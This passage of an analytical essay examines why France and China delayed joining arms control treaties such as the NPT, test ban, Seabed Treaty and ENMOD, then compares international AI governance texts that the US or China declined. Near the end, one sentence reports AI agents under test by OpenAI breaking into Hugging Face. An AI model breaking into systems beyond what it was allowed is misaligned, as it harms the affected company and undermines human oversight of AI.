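If the accounts are right, China did what the NPT most clearly forbids a nuclear power to do, and no inspection agreement could have made it lawful. By contrast, whether the treaty forbade exports like France's depends on how strictly one reads it.

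But membership alone probably would not have prevented the help. In 1994 and 1995, after China had joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to a Pakistani laboratory closed to inspectors. After American protests, China promised in May 1996 not to assist uninspected plants. As with the French reprocessing plant, direct pressure from Washington seems to have changed the supplier's behaviour more than the treaty did.

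### France's ban on biological weapons

France passed its own law against biological weapons on 9 June 1972, two months after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The law prohibited developing, producing, possessing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring them, which was nearly everything the convention banned. France had worked on such weapons earlier in the century, so the law banned something the country had been able to do.

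The law was less useful to other governments than French membership would have been, because France's parliament could repeal it and other countries could not use the convention's complaint procedure against France. Still, France accepted the convention's main rule at home while the Soviet Union, which had helped write the convention, secretly broke it.

China had no equivalent law in those years. The State Department has long judged that China had an offensive biological programme before it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, while China says it has never had one. There is too little public evidence to tell which is right.

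The Soviet programme also shows that a country with no known programme may still have one. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the programme's size only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. A smaller French or Chinese programme would have been easier to hide.

### The seabed and environmental weapons

No French or Chinese programme to put nuclear weapons on the deep seabed is publicly known. The closest activity was French nuclear testing at Moruroa atoll in Polynesia. Bergkvist and Ferm explain that after years of drilling test shafts into the atoll's land, engineers feared that they were damaging it and began to drill beneath the lagoon instead. The Seabed Treaty's ban on test structures exempts a 12-mile coastal zone, which includes the lagoon, so France could have joined the treaty and gone on drilling.

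Neither country is known to have had an environmental weapon either. China has seeded clouds since 1958 to bring rain and reduce hail, but ENMOD restricts only hostile uses. Jarose notes in *A Sleeping Giant?* that states never developed weapons that cause natural disasters. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken write in *ENMOD* that the convention has never led to a formal complaint or court case against anyone, party or not.

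The fact that France and China did not put missiles on the ocean floor or cause earthquakes is weak evidence of restraint, because no other country was doing these things either. We would expect the same record whether or not the two governments respected the rules. The test ban prohibited nuclear tests that both governments wanted to carry out and did, so those tests are much better evidence of how refusing to join a treaty can matter.

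The line between the two kinds of treaty depends partly on how broadly one reads ENMOD. Jarose argues that the treaty also covers simple methods such as burning and poisoning, if they cause enough damage. The parties agreed in 1992 that it could cover herbicides that upset a region's ecological balance. On that reading, ENMOD restricts tactics that armies have used, and France's absence could matter more in a future war than it has so far.

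### What the absences cost the parties

French fallout continued to reach Australia, New Zealand and other treaty parties in the Pacific. For the superpowers, the main risk was that France and China would improve their weapons while the treaty parties held back.

The United States and Britain had planned for tests by countries outside the treaty. Their draft of August 1962 would have let a party withdraw if such a country carried out nuclear explosions that threatened the party's security. The Office of the Historian's list of telegrams shows that on 19 July 1963 the negotiators were also discussing a Soviet withdrawal clause. The final text mentions only "extraordinary events", which is broad enough to include a French or Chinese test. No party has used the clause, though such tests began 14 months after the treaty opened for signature.

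The Soviet draft of the treaty named France as an original signatory. According to the Office of the Historian's note on the talks, Khrushchev agreed to remove France when Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later. So neither superpower made French membership a condition for starting the treaty.

Burr and Montford (2003) show in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that Kennedy's advisers hoped a treaty would put pressure on China to stop its nuclear programme, or at least isolate it. Some doubted that it would work but "believed it was worth a try". China stayed out of the treaty and continued its programme. Khrushchev had been calmer than the Americans about a Chinese bomb, and told them that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. However, Hughes (1963) judged in a State Department intelligence paper, *Soviet Attitude Toward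 Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, that Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb.

In September 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a complete ban on nuclear tests that would start only after all the nuclear powers had joined, which gave France and China a veto. During talks with the United States and Britain from 1977, it dropped this demand and accepted a ban without France and China for an initial three years. It could have reconsidered if those two countries had continued testing after that.

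The absence of France and China therefore made the proposed ban shorter, but it probably did not prevent a treaty. The talks ended in 1980 without one. The three negotiating governments had disagreed about monitoring equipment, American weapons laboratories worried that they could not maintain old warheads without tests, and US-Soviet relations had collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

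China's neighbours were the most exposed to its absence from the NPT. According to the French Foreign Ministry's note of July 1968, the "Chinese problem" made Pakistan, Burma and Nepal wary of the treaty. Nepal joined in 1970, long before China, while Burma joined nine months after China and Pakistan has never joined. French officials also remarked that Tanzania and Zambia, two of the four countries that voted against the treaty, had just signed an economic agreement with China. Both joined the year before China did, so if Chinese influence had kept them out, it no longer did by then.

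Much of this fear was about China's bomb, which the NPT would have let it keep. The threat of Chinese nuclear missiles was also the main reason the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave for the limited missile defence system he announced in September 1967.

The best evidence that parties could tolerate tests by others comes from the 1990s, when the superpowers had stopped testing. President Clinton extended the American pause on condition that no other country tested. China tested in 1993 and continued until 1996, and France carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996. Bergkvist and Ferm record that the United States still chose not to resume. It had already carried out more than a thousand tests, over four times as many as France and China combined, so waiting put it at little disadvantage.

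## When each country joined, and what had changed by then

France and China joined these treaties in bursts separated by long gaps. A cause must come before its effect, so the dates can rule out some explanations that official statements leave open. Five explanations are worth testing this way.

- A seat in the forum. If exclusion from the drafting was the obstacle, each country should have begun joining treaties soon after it took a seat in Geneva.
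- A mature weapons programme. Each country should have joined a treaty once it no longer needed what the treaty banned.
- The end of the Cold War. The accessions should fall in or soon after 1989–91.
- Standing and pressure. The accessions should follow criticism from other governments, or come when staying out had become unusual.
- No cost. France and China should have joined the treaties that asked nothing of them.

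### How the Geneva committee lost its co-chairmen

On 21 December 1976, eleven days after the vote on ENMOD, the General Assembly decided to hold a special session on disarmament, which non-aligned countries had proposed. According to a report printed for the US Congress, 54 states, led by Argentina's ambassador Carlos Ortiz de Rozas, held 42 plenary meetings over about 13 months to prepare for it. In 1962, by contrast, the Geneva committee had accepted the superpowers' rules of procedure in fifteen minutes.

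France and China both took part this time. The United Nations disarmament yearbook for 1978 lists a French preparatory paper separately from those of the other Western states. China proposed amendments to the section on negotiating bodies, according to a list of the session's documents kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

The session ended on 30 June 1978 with a Final Document, which its main committee had adopted by consensus early that morning, according to the United Nations record. The document justified reform on the grounds that the existing bodies had not produced adequate results and that the Assembly attached "great importance to the participation of all the nuclear-weapon States". The new Committee on Disarmament would be open to all five of those states and to 32 to 35 other countries. Its members would take turns as chair for a month each, write their own rules and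 agenda, and decide everything by consensus. Countries outside the committee could submit proposals, and most meetings would be public.

The Assembly also dealt with Mexico's complaint about ENMOD by saying that any draft treaty sent to it for approval should from then on receive a "full review".

France took its seat when the new committee opened in January 1979, and China followed in February 1980. It is unclear why China waited a year. China may have lacked people who knew the subject, since it had never taken part in a negotiation of this kind.

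The consensus rule protected France and China by letting each block any text it disliked, but it gave every other member the same power. In 2005 China's State Council Information Office complained that the committee's successor, the Conference on Disarmament, had been unable for years to do substantive work. Meier and Staack (2022) write in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* that Pakistan has used the rule for decades to prevent talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and that many observers suspect China is content to let it.

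France and China were slow to join the older treaties after taking their seats in Geneva. China joined none of the six for almost four years, and France joined no additional ones for more than five. The reform had changed how governments would write future treaties, but it had not changed the text of those already in force.

### The accessions of 1983–84

China joined the Outer Space Treaty in December 1983 and the Biological Weapons Convention in November 1984, seven weeks after France. The end of the Cold War cannot explain these decisions, because relations between Washington and Moscow were then as bad as they had been for twenty years. Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe in November 1983.

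Meier and Staack link the change in Chinese policy to the country's economic opening. The other organisations and treaties China joined in these years support this explanation. The People's Republic took China's seat in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1980, joined the Antarctic Treaty in June 1983 and became a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, in January 1984. Few of these steps had anything to do with disarmament, so it seems more likely that China had adopted a general policy of joining international bodies than that it had changed its mind about arms treaties.

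The opening also made stable relations with the United States more important to China's leaders, who needed them for technology and export markets, as Medeiros (2002) explains in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on American and Chinese diplomacy. Between 1981 and 1985 the two governments were negotiating an agreement on civilian nuclear trade, and American officials wanted evidence that China would not help other countries build weapons. Joining the IAEA helped provide that evidence, but joining a ban on biological weapons seems less likely to have done so.

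China had a more practical reason to join the Outer Space Treaty. In April 1984 it put its first communications satellite into a high orbit above the equator, and it soon offered to launch satellites for foreign customers. The treaty gives countries with space programmes useful rights, including the return of objects that land abroad. France was in a similar position when it joined in 1970.

When China joined the biological convention, it attached a declaration that listed the text's defects. The convention did not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, had no effective verification system, and lacked strong sanctions to support its procedure for complaints to the Security Council. China hoped the parties would correct these defects later. It also recalled that it had been a victim of such weapons, which Japan had used in China in the 1930s and 1940s, and declared Taipei's signature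 and ratification void.

The declaration shows that China joined the treaty even though it still thought the text was badly written. France also joined without any change to the text.

It is unclear why both governments joined in the same autumn. Their new seats on the Geneva committee may have mattered here. The committee was working on a ban on chemical weapons, after UN experts had confirmed in March 1984 that such weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. A government that asked for strict inspection of chemical weapons would have looked odd if it had not joined the existing ban on biological ones. These two accessions fit the forum explanation better than any of the others, though the link is only plausible.

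### The seabed treaty and China's declarations

China joined the Seabed Treaty on 28 February 1991, a little over twenty years after it opened for signature. It attached two statements, which the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* prints in full. In one, China rejected Taipei's earlier signature and ratification. In the other, it said that nothing in the treaty affected its rights over its territorial sea or over the waters, seabed and subsoil next to it.

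The second statement addresses the concern from 1972, when China was defending coastal states that claimed wide areas of ocean. But China could have made such a statement at any time in the previous twenty years, because several other countries had done so.

| Country | When it made its statement | What it claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | On signing in 1971 and ratifying in 1988 | Nothing in the treaty limits its sovereign rights off its coast |
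| Canada | On ratifying in 1972 | No other state may put weapons on its continental shelf, and it may remove any that it finds |
| India | On acceding in 1973 | It may inspect, remove or destroy any foreign military device on its shelf |
| Mexico | On acceding in 1984 | Much the same as India |
| China | On acceding in 1991 | Nothing in the treaty limits its rights in its territorial sea and the area next to it |

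China asked for less than India had, since it did not claim a right to destroy anything. In 1976, West Germany responded that the Canadian, Indian and Yugoslav statements gave those countries no rights beyond existing international law, but its objection did not keep any country out of the treaty.

The law of the sea had also changed in China's favour. The 1982 convention, which China signed that December, recognised a territorial sea of 12 miles and gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 miles out. After that, joining the Seabed Treaty no longer meant taking sides against Latin American claims. China still waited more than eight years to join, so the dispute over maritime limits may explain why it stayed out in the 1970s but not in the late 1980s.

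Events in the months before February 1991 are a better clue. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011) records several damaging press reports about Chinese exports. In September and October 1990, British newspapers reported that Chinese companies had sold Iraq a chemical used in nuclear weapons and missile fuel, in breach of a UN embargo. In January 1991, a British newsletter claimed that China had sold nuclear warheads to Saudi Arabia. China denied both reports. Western governments had already imposed sanctions on China after its army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. China could look more responsible by joining an arms treaty that required no change in its forces.

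This is an inference from timing. One weakness is that China could not have expected much credit for joining the Seabed Treaty, since hardly anyone outside the disarmament field paid attention to it by then.

China's votes on a test ban were also softening. In December 1990 the General Assembly again called for a complete ban on nuclear tests, by 140 votes to 2. China abstained, although it had voted against a similar resolution in 1976. The United States and France cast the two votes against.

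### Why both joined the NPT in 1992

There is more evidence about the NPT than about any other accession, and the order of events matters.

- August 1990: France and China attend the treaty's fourth review conference as observers.
- April 1991: the press reports that China is building a nuclear reactor in Algeria.
- 3 June 1991: France announces that it will join.
- 10 August 1991: China announces that it will join "in principle".
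- 27 September 1991: the United States announces that it will withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from most foreign bases.
- December 1991: the Soviet Union dissolves.
- March and August 1992: China and then France become parties.

Both governments decided to join while the Soviet Union still existed, so if the end of the Cold War was the cause, the thaw of 1989–91 mattered rather than the Soviet collapse. For China, the thaw was partly in its own relations with Moscow. Its prime minister, Li Peng, had signed a ten-year economic agreement there in April 1990, and China could no longer easily describe the NPT as part of a Soviet plan to encircle it.

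China's criticism of the treaty had already narrowed. In 1968 it rejected the whole text as unequal. In a paper for the 1990 conference, quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it wrote that the treaty's "main flaw" was that it did not ban stationing nuclear weapons in countries that had none of their own. The American withdrawal, which included weapons in South Korea, removed part of this grievance. But China had announced its decision to join seven weeks earlier, so the withdrawal cannot have caused it.

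#### France

France said it was joining because of the danger of proliferation. President François Mitterrand's government announced the decision to join as part of a wider disarmament plan, three months after the Gulf War. The war had drawn attention to Iraq's weapons, and French companies had built Iraq's Osirak reactor. But UN inspectors did not uncover the full extent of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment until the weeks after the announcement, so that discovery can only have confirmed the decision.

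France had also become isolated. Spain joined the NPT in 1987, leaving France the only European Community member outside it, just as the Community was negotiating a common foreign policy. West Germany's nuclear status, which had interested French officials so much in 1968, was also settled. The 1990 treaty on German unification repeated Germany's promise not to have nuclear weapons.

The French weapons programme is very unlikely to have determined when France joined the NPT. The treaty had never restricted French bombs, and France was still testing them when it announced its decision to join. It suspended testing in April 1992 and resumed for a final series three years later. On exports, France had said since 1968 that it would act as if it were a party to the treaty.

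Historians have written less about this decision than about China's, partly because French papers on defence secrets usually stay closed for fifty years. They do not yet have an internal note for 1991 like the Foreign Ministry's note of July 1968. The reasons above are based on the sequence of events and France's public statements, so they are hard to rank.

#### China

France's announcement left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. Ten weeks later, China announced that it would join too. It did so during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first leader of a major industrial democracy to come to Beijing since the Tiananmen killings. The timing is good evidence that standing mattered to China, because a government that did not care about its image could have sent a letter to the depositaries on any other day.

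China was also under pressure over Algeria. According to Medeiros, the United States asked China to have the IAEA inspect the reactor there. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied on 30 April that it had signed the contract in February 1983, before it joined the agency, and so had no duty to require inspections. Two days later Algeria said it would accept inspections. Roland Dumas, the French foreign minister, had raised the matter in Beijing that same month, weeks before France announced it would join the NPT itself.

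The affair also caused resentment, some of it justified. Chinese officials had given an American ambassador a copy of the Algerian contract in late 1988. His office failed to pass it on, so in 1991 the rest of the American government believed it had uncovered a secret.

When China joined the NPT in March 1992, it again declared Taipei's signature and ratification void. It also said that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a step towards banning them completely, rather than an end in itself. That was a milder version of its position in 1963. Two months later, China carried out its most powerful underground test, which the treaty did not forbid.

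Both governments had another reason to join by the middle of the 1990s. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, so its parties had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. Only parties could take part in that decision, so France and China gained a say by joining in 1992, though they had no part in writing the treaty. The decision mattered to them because they are two of the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The parties extended it indefinitely, without a vote.

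### China joins ENMOD

China joined ENMOD on 8 June 2005, more than 25 years after it took its seat in Geneva. The government's policy paper of that September ends with a list of the treaties China has joined, but gives no reason for joining ENMOD. China did not need to repeat its usual declaration about Taipei, because Taipei had lost its UN seat before ENMOD existed and had never signed the treaty.

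China joined ENMOD in 2005, although nothing about environmental weapons seems to have changed that year. By then it had joined almost every other major arms treaty, and in 2004 it had entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an exporters' group that began meeting in London in 1975. Officials were most likely filling one of the last gaps in the record, perhaps with the policy paper in mind. If so, we can learn little from the accession about what had kept China out, except that nobody in Beijing had thought the treaty urgent.

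### Testing the explanations

The table marks how well each explanation fits the date of each accession. The last column marks only whether the treaty required much.

| Accession | Seat in Geneva | Mature weapons programme | End of the Cold War | Standing and pressure | Little or no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Outer Space Treaty, 1983 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| France, Biological Weapons Convention, 1984 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
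| China, Biological Weapons Convention, 1984 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Probably |
| China, Seabed Treaty, 1991 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| China, NPT, 1992 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| France, NPT, 1992 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China, ENMOD, 2005 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |

The entry "probably" reflects the American claim that China had a biological weapons programme before 1984. The NPT constrained China to some extent because China sold nuclear equipment to countries that did not accept full inspection.

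Every treaty in the table required little of the country that joined it, but this does not explain any of the dates. The seabed ban would have required as little of China in 1972 as it did in 1991, when China joined. Light obligations make it possible to join at any time, so something else must explain why a government joined in a particular year.

China joined ENMOD 25 years after it arrived in Geneva, which counts heavily against the forum explanation. So does France's decision to join the Outer Space Treaty in 1970, while its Geneva seat was still empty, although France did have a seat on the UN subcommittee that had drafted that treaty. A seat may well make a government more willing to join later treaties, as the prompt signatures of the 1990s suggest, but it did much less to bring governments into the older ones.

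The weapons explanation fits the 1963 test ban better than any other treaty, but it doesn't easily explain why France and China stayed out after they stopped testing in the atmosphere, France in 1974 and China in 1980. From then on the ban would have restricted them very little, yet neither joined before the 1996 treaty made it largely redundant. They may have wanted to keep the option of returning to atmospheric tests, which China did not rule out until 1986, but that doesn't explain why China stayed out for the next ten years.

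France has still not joined the Seabed Treaty or ENMOD, although four of the five explanations imply it should have joined decades ago. It has had its Geneva seat since 1979, it finished nuclear testing in 1996, the Cold War is long over, and neither treaty would burden it much.

Of the explanations tested here, standing and pressure fit the evidence best. Other governments cared whether France was in the NPT, and it joined. Nobody has made a serious effort to bring France into the Seabed Treaty or ENMOD, and it has stayed out of both. China fits less well, because it joined both of those treaties although nobody was pressing it to. Concern for standing can explain that only if it includes wanting a complete record of treaty membership, and an explanation that can be broadened so easily is hard to disprove.

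### Pressure, conviction or calculation

Scholars have mostly studied China's policy as a whole, with the NPT as the main example. In the mid-1990s Banning Garrett and Bonnie Glaser interviewed Chinese officials, officers and researchers for *Chinese Perspectives on Nuclear Arms Control*. Garrett and Glaser described a government that still judged agreements mainly by their effect on its security but did not want to be the only country holding out. Wendy Frieman's article *New Members of the Club* (1996) followed China's participation from 1980 to 1995 and paid more attention to the growing number of Chinese arms control specialists.

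Medeiros, who spent ten months in Beijing in 2000 and interviewed officials on both sides, gives the United States much of the credit. He argues that American incentives and threats persuaded China to join agreements and sometimes forced it to comply. But he also says this influence was limited by whether Chinese leaders accepted a particular rule, what else they wanted from foreign policy, and whether the bureaucracy could carry the rule out. American pressure worked better on nuclear exports than on missiles.

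Medeiros's own account of Iran shows how narrow the effect could be. The United States wanted China to stop all nuclear trade with Iran. The NPT did not require this, because Iran was a party to the treaty and accepted inspections. Between 1990 and 1996 China cancelled two reactor sales, each time when its relations with the United States were delicate, but it went ahead with other deals. Medeiros calls the cancellations tactical concessions.

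The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written to brief American legislators, also says that China responded to pressure from the United States and others. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, testimony from an American research institute, gives more weight to China's own growing awareness of the problem. Each explanation may fit different decisions. China's acceptance of inspections in Algeria looks like a response to pressure, but it joined ENMOD without being threatened.

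Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, asked whether Chinese leaders had come to believe in arms control or had only adjusted their tactics. In a 1996 article, he concluded that the change was mostly tactical. His book *Social States* (2008), which draws on interviews with Chinese arms control officials, argues that taking part in institutions changed China's behaviour, largely because its diplomats disliked being isolated in them. His strongest example is the 1996 test ban, which China signed without receiving payment, even though it limited China's weapons while the United States was far ahead.

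If Johnston is right, the Geneva seat mattered in a way that accession dates do not show. It exposed Chinese diplomats to other governments' opinion year after year, and its main effect, China's signature of the 1996 treaty, came sixteen years after they arrived. The objection is that China has never ratified the treaty. A signature obliges a government not to defeat a treaty's purpose, which is a weaker commitment than full membership.

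Gallagher (2019) gives a very different account in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, using official statements and the writings of Chinese experts. In her view, China has always preferred broad promises about behaviour, such as no first use, while the United States has preferred numerical limits with detailed inspection. She argues that China cooperated when its leaders believed that others were moving towards the Chinese approach. She rejects both the idea that China joined in when its weapons had caught up and the idea that its officials learned to think like Americans.

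Gallagher's account fits 1991–92 quite well, because Washington and Moscow were then making the deep cuts in their arsenals that China had demanded for years. It fits 1983–84 badly, because the superpowers were building new missiles and the United States had just announced a large missile defence programme. China's economic opening explains those years better.

How far China's policy had changed also depends on the standard used to judge it. Frieman's *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation*, which covers 1985 to 2001, separates what the United States expected of China from what international agreements required. China did not always meet American expectations, but its conduct was acceptable by the international standard. An American official could see the sale of reactors to Iran as a breach of faith, for example, while a Chinese official could see it as allowed under the treaty.

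### China after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Since at least 2019, the United States had wanted China to take part in any new talks, but China refused. Its Foreign Ministry said that China's nuclear forces were nowhere near the size of America's or Russia's and that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

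In the 1960s China condemned agreements between the two superpowers as collusion. In 2026 it regretted that the last agreement between Washington and Moscow had lapsed, and wanted them to make another. It complained that others wanted to include China too soon.

Shortly before, China's State Council Information Office had issued a policy paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of damaging arms control by withdrawing from agreements. This almost reverses China's charge of 1963, when it attacked the United States for making an agreement.

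The paper still puts the main duty to disarm on the countries with the largest arsenals, as in 2005. It also says that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and presents China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first as the best kind of transparency.

The argument from numbers is reasonable. China has around 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 in their military stockpiles. Equal limits would either let China build several times as many weapons as it has now or require cuts that neither the United States nor Russia would accept, and unequal limits would write China's inferiority into a treaty. Meier and Staack add that China fears American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, which could threaten a small nuclear force more than a large one. They expect China to stay out while the gap remains large, and to refuse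 any limit that does not also apply to the United States.

But China has not said how small the gap must become, and its earlier conditions give some reason for doubt. In 1982 it wanted the superpowers to halt their weapons programmes and halve their arsenals before it would join in. In February 1990 its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, was still asking them for a 50 per cent cut, and a month later he said that China was willing to attend nuclear disarmament conferences with the other nuclear powers. American and Russian stockpiles have since fallen by more than four-fifths. The two countries have therefore met the condition on cuts, but not the one on weapons programmes, because they have gone on improving their weapons.

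Gallagher wrote in 2019 that China had not yet begun a major nuclear build-up. By most outside estimates, its arsenal has roughly doubled since then. If the build-up continues, China will lose the reason it now gives for refusing and have more weapons to bargain with.

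## AI agreements made without a major AI power

The United States and China build nearly all of the most advanced AI models, so an AI agreement that either country stays out of leaves out much of what it is meant to govern. Unlike the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, they have not written the main agreements together. Other governments and international organisations wrote most of these agreements, and one or both countries have declined to join several.

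The Netherlands and Taiwan also control something AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines required to produce advanced chips, and Taiwan's factories make most of those chips. The Dutch government has helped write some of the agreements, but Taiwan is absent from nearly all of them because most governments do not recognise it and it has no UN seat.

| Text | Who drafted it | Who was in the room | Major AI power missing | Reason it gave | Binding? |
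|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | Governments the US consulted | China | None specific | No |
| REAIM military AI summit, The Hague, 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Both powers | None | – | No |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts | Both powers | China | None specific | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Council of Europe | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the US | China, which could not sign; the US signed but has not ratified | None | Yes, but not yet in force |
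| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | Both powers | United States | Fear of excessive regulation | No |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly | All UN members | United States opposes the panel | The UN is exceeding its role | Creates two bodies, but no rules for states |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain and partners | Both powers | United States and China | Unclear | No |
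| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | India | Both powers | None | – | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China | Unclear | Almost certainly the United States | Rejects global governance of AI in general | Unclear |

Only the Council of Europe convention is clearly a treaty with rules about AI. Governments give up very little by refusing a non-binding text and can later ignore one they endorsed, so these decisions are weaker evidence of policy than a refusal to join the NPT was. The oldest of the texts dates from 2023, so it is also too early to learn much from them about late accession.

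### Texts made without China

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. Its convention requires parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, lists 11 non-member states that took part in drafting it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China.

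China could have signed the Seabed Treaty, but it has never had the chance to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it has not exactly refused it. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* says that any country in the world can join. But a country that did not help to draft the convention must wait until it is in force, and then needs an invitation that all the existing parties support.

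The United States took part in the negotiations and argued for rules that would cover public bodies but not private companies. The final text lets each government choose how to deal with companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its own AI law.

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, but has not ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU that May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Most of the governments that wrote the treaty are not parties to it, so we can infer almost nothing from China's absence.

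China was free to endorse the American declaration on military AI. The State Department presented a first version in The Hague in February 2023, consulted other governments and published a revised text that November. Under the declaration, armed forces should use AI in line with international law, train the people who operate it and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China had not, and its specific reasons are unclear.

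The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) allow a better comparison because the United States and China took part each time. Both endorsed the first text, a short "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023. The second, a "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in September 2024, was more detailed, and China declined to endorse it. Its Foreign Ministry did not say why, but a spokeswoman pointed to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and said China would remain open to working with others.

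By the third summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China would endorse the joint declaration. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present signed it, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story published in Dawn (Waldersee, 2026). (The story also says that China stayed out of both earlier texts, but China endorsed the 2023 one.) Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign.

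The text would have required little of governments, and it's hard to identify anything the American or Chinese military would have had to stop doing. It contains 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and careful testing. Governments would share information about how they oversee military AI only where national security allowed. *REAIM Pathways to Action*, from Spain's Foreign Ministry, begins with the statement that military AI can and should contribute to peace.

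Endorsements have continued, but slowly. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 later that month, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text and more than 50 for The Hague text. By July, the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had reached 45, including France, Britain, Japan and Pakistan, but not India or Russia.

The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts under President Biden and refused the third under President Trump. The change of government is a more likely reason for that refusal than anything in the text. China's refusal to endorse the text in Seoul had no similarly obvious cause.

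### How China describes exclusive groups

The arms control policy paper that China's State Council Information Office published in November 2025 gives the fullest official account of China's general view. China wants the UN to play the main role in making rules for AI, outer space and cyberspace, with all countries taking part and developing countries having more say. It objects to "discriminatory and exclusive rules, standards, and codes of conduct" made by blocs of countries. It says such rules cannot replace norms that everyone accepts and do not justify sanctions on other countries.

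The paper does not name the blocs. The American declaration is probably one target, since the United States wrote this code of conduct and then offered it to others. The REAIM texts fit less well, because China attended those summits and endorsed one of the texts.

On military AI, the office says that humans must bear final responsibility and keep weapons under their control. This is close to the central principle of the texts from Seoul and A Coruña, so China probably objected to them for other reasons. The office also opposes "overextending the concept of national security" and says that countries should remove barriers to technology. Both points are aimed mainly at American restrictions on chip exports, which matter far more to China than any declaration.

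The complaint about who does the drafting resembles China's old charge of superpower collusion, but China now directs it at groups of American allies. The paper does not rule out talks between major countries.

China has also revived its argument that those who are ahead want others to stop. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion article, notes that he also called for tighter export controls to preserve democracies' lead. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering. The suspicion was reasonable, since Amodei openly wanted democracies to keep their lead. But he was a company executive, and his own government did not support his proposal.

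China's answer to exclusive groups is its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. The Brussels Times dates its founding to 29 July 2026. The American government has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, so it is very unlikely to have joined. It matters more how much China let other members change the founding text, because an organisation that China designed and then opened to others would be exclusive in the way China criticises.

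### Texts made without the United States

The Paris summit of February 2025, which France and India co-chaired, produced a statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. About 60 countries endorsed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The statement imposed no regulation, so this does not explain the American refusal well, though he may have feared that it would lead to regulation.

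Britain was also missing from the list of signatories, but its explanation was almost the opposite. Its government said the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

American officials have been more consistent about the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a panel of 40 scientific experts to assess AI research and a yearly dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern AI. The following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

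When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States called for a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. The US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel cannot impose anything on the United States. It reviews evidence, and its experts, two of them American, do not represent their governments. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel's findings could lead to. If the panel says safeguards are failing, other countries can more easily demand rules, and it has begun to say so. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

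The United States and China, however, both endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. India's government counted 88 countries and organisations that endorsed it. Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI in his speech at the summit. So the Trump administration is willing to endorse an international text on AI if it is voluntary and creates no body that might later claim authority.

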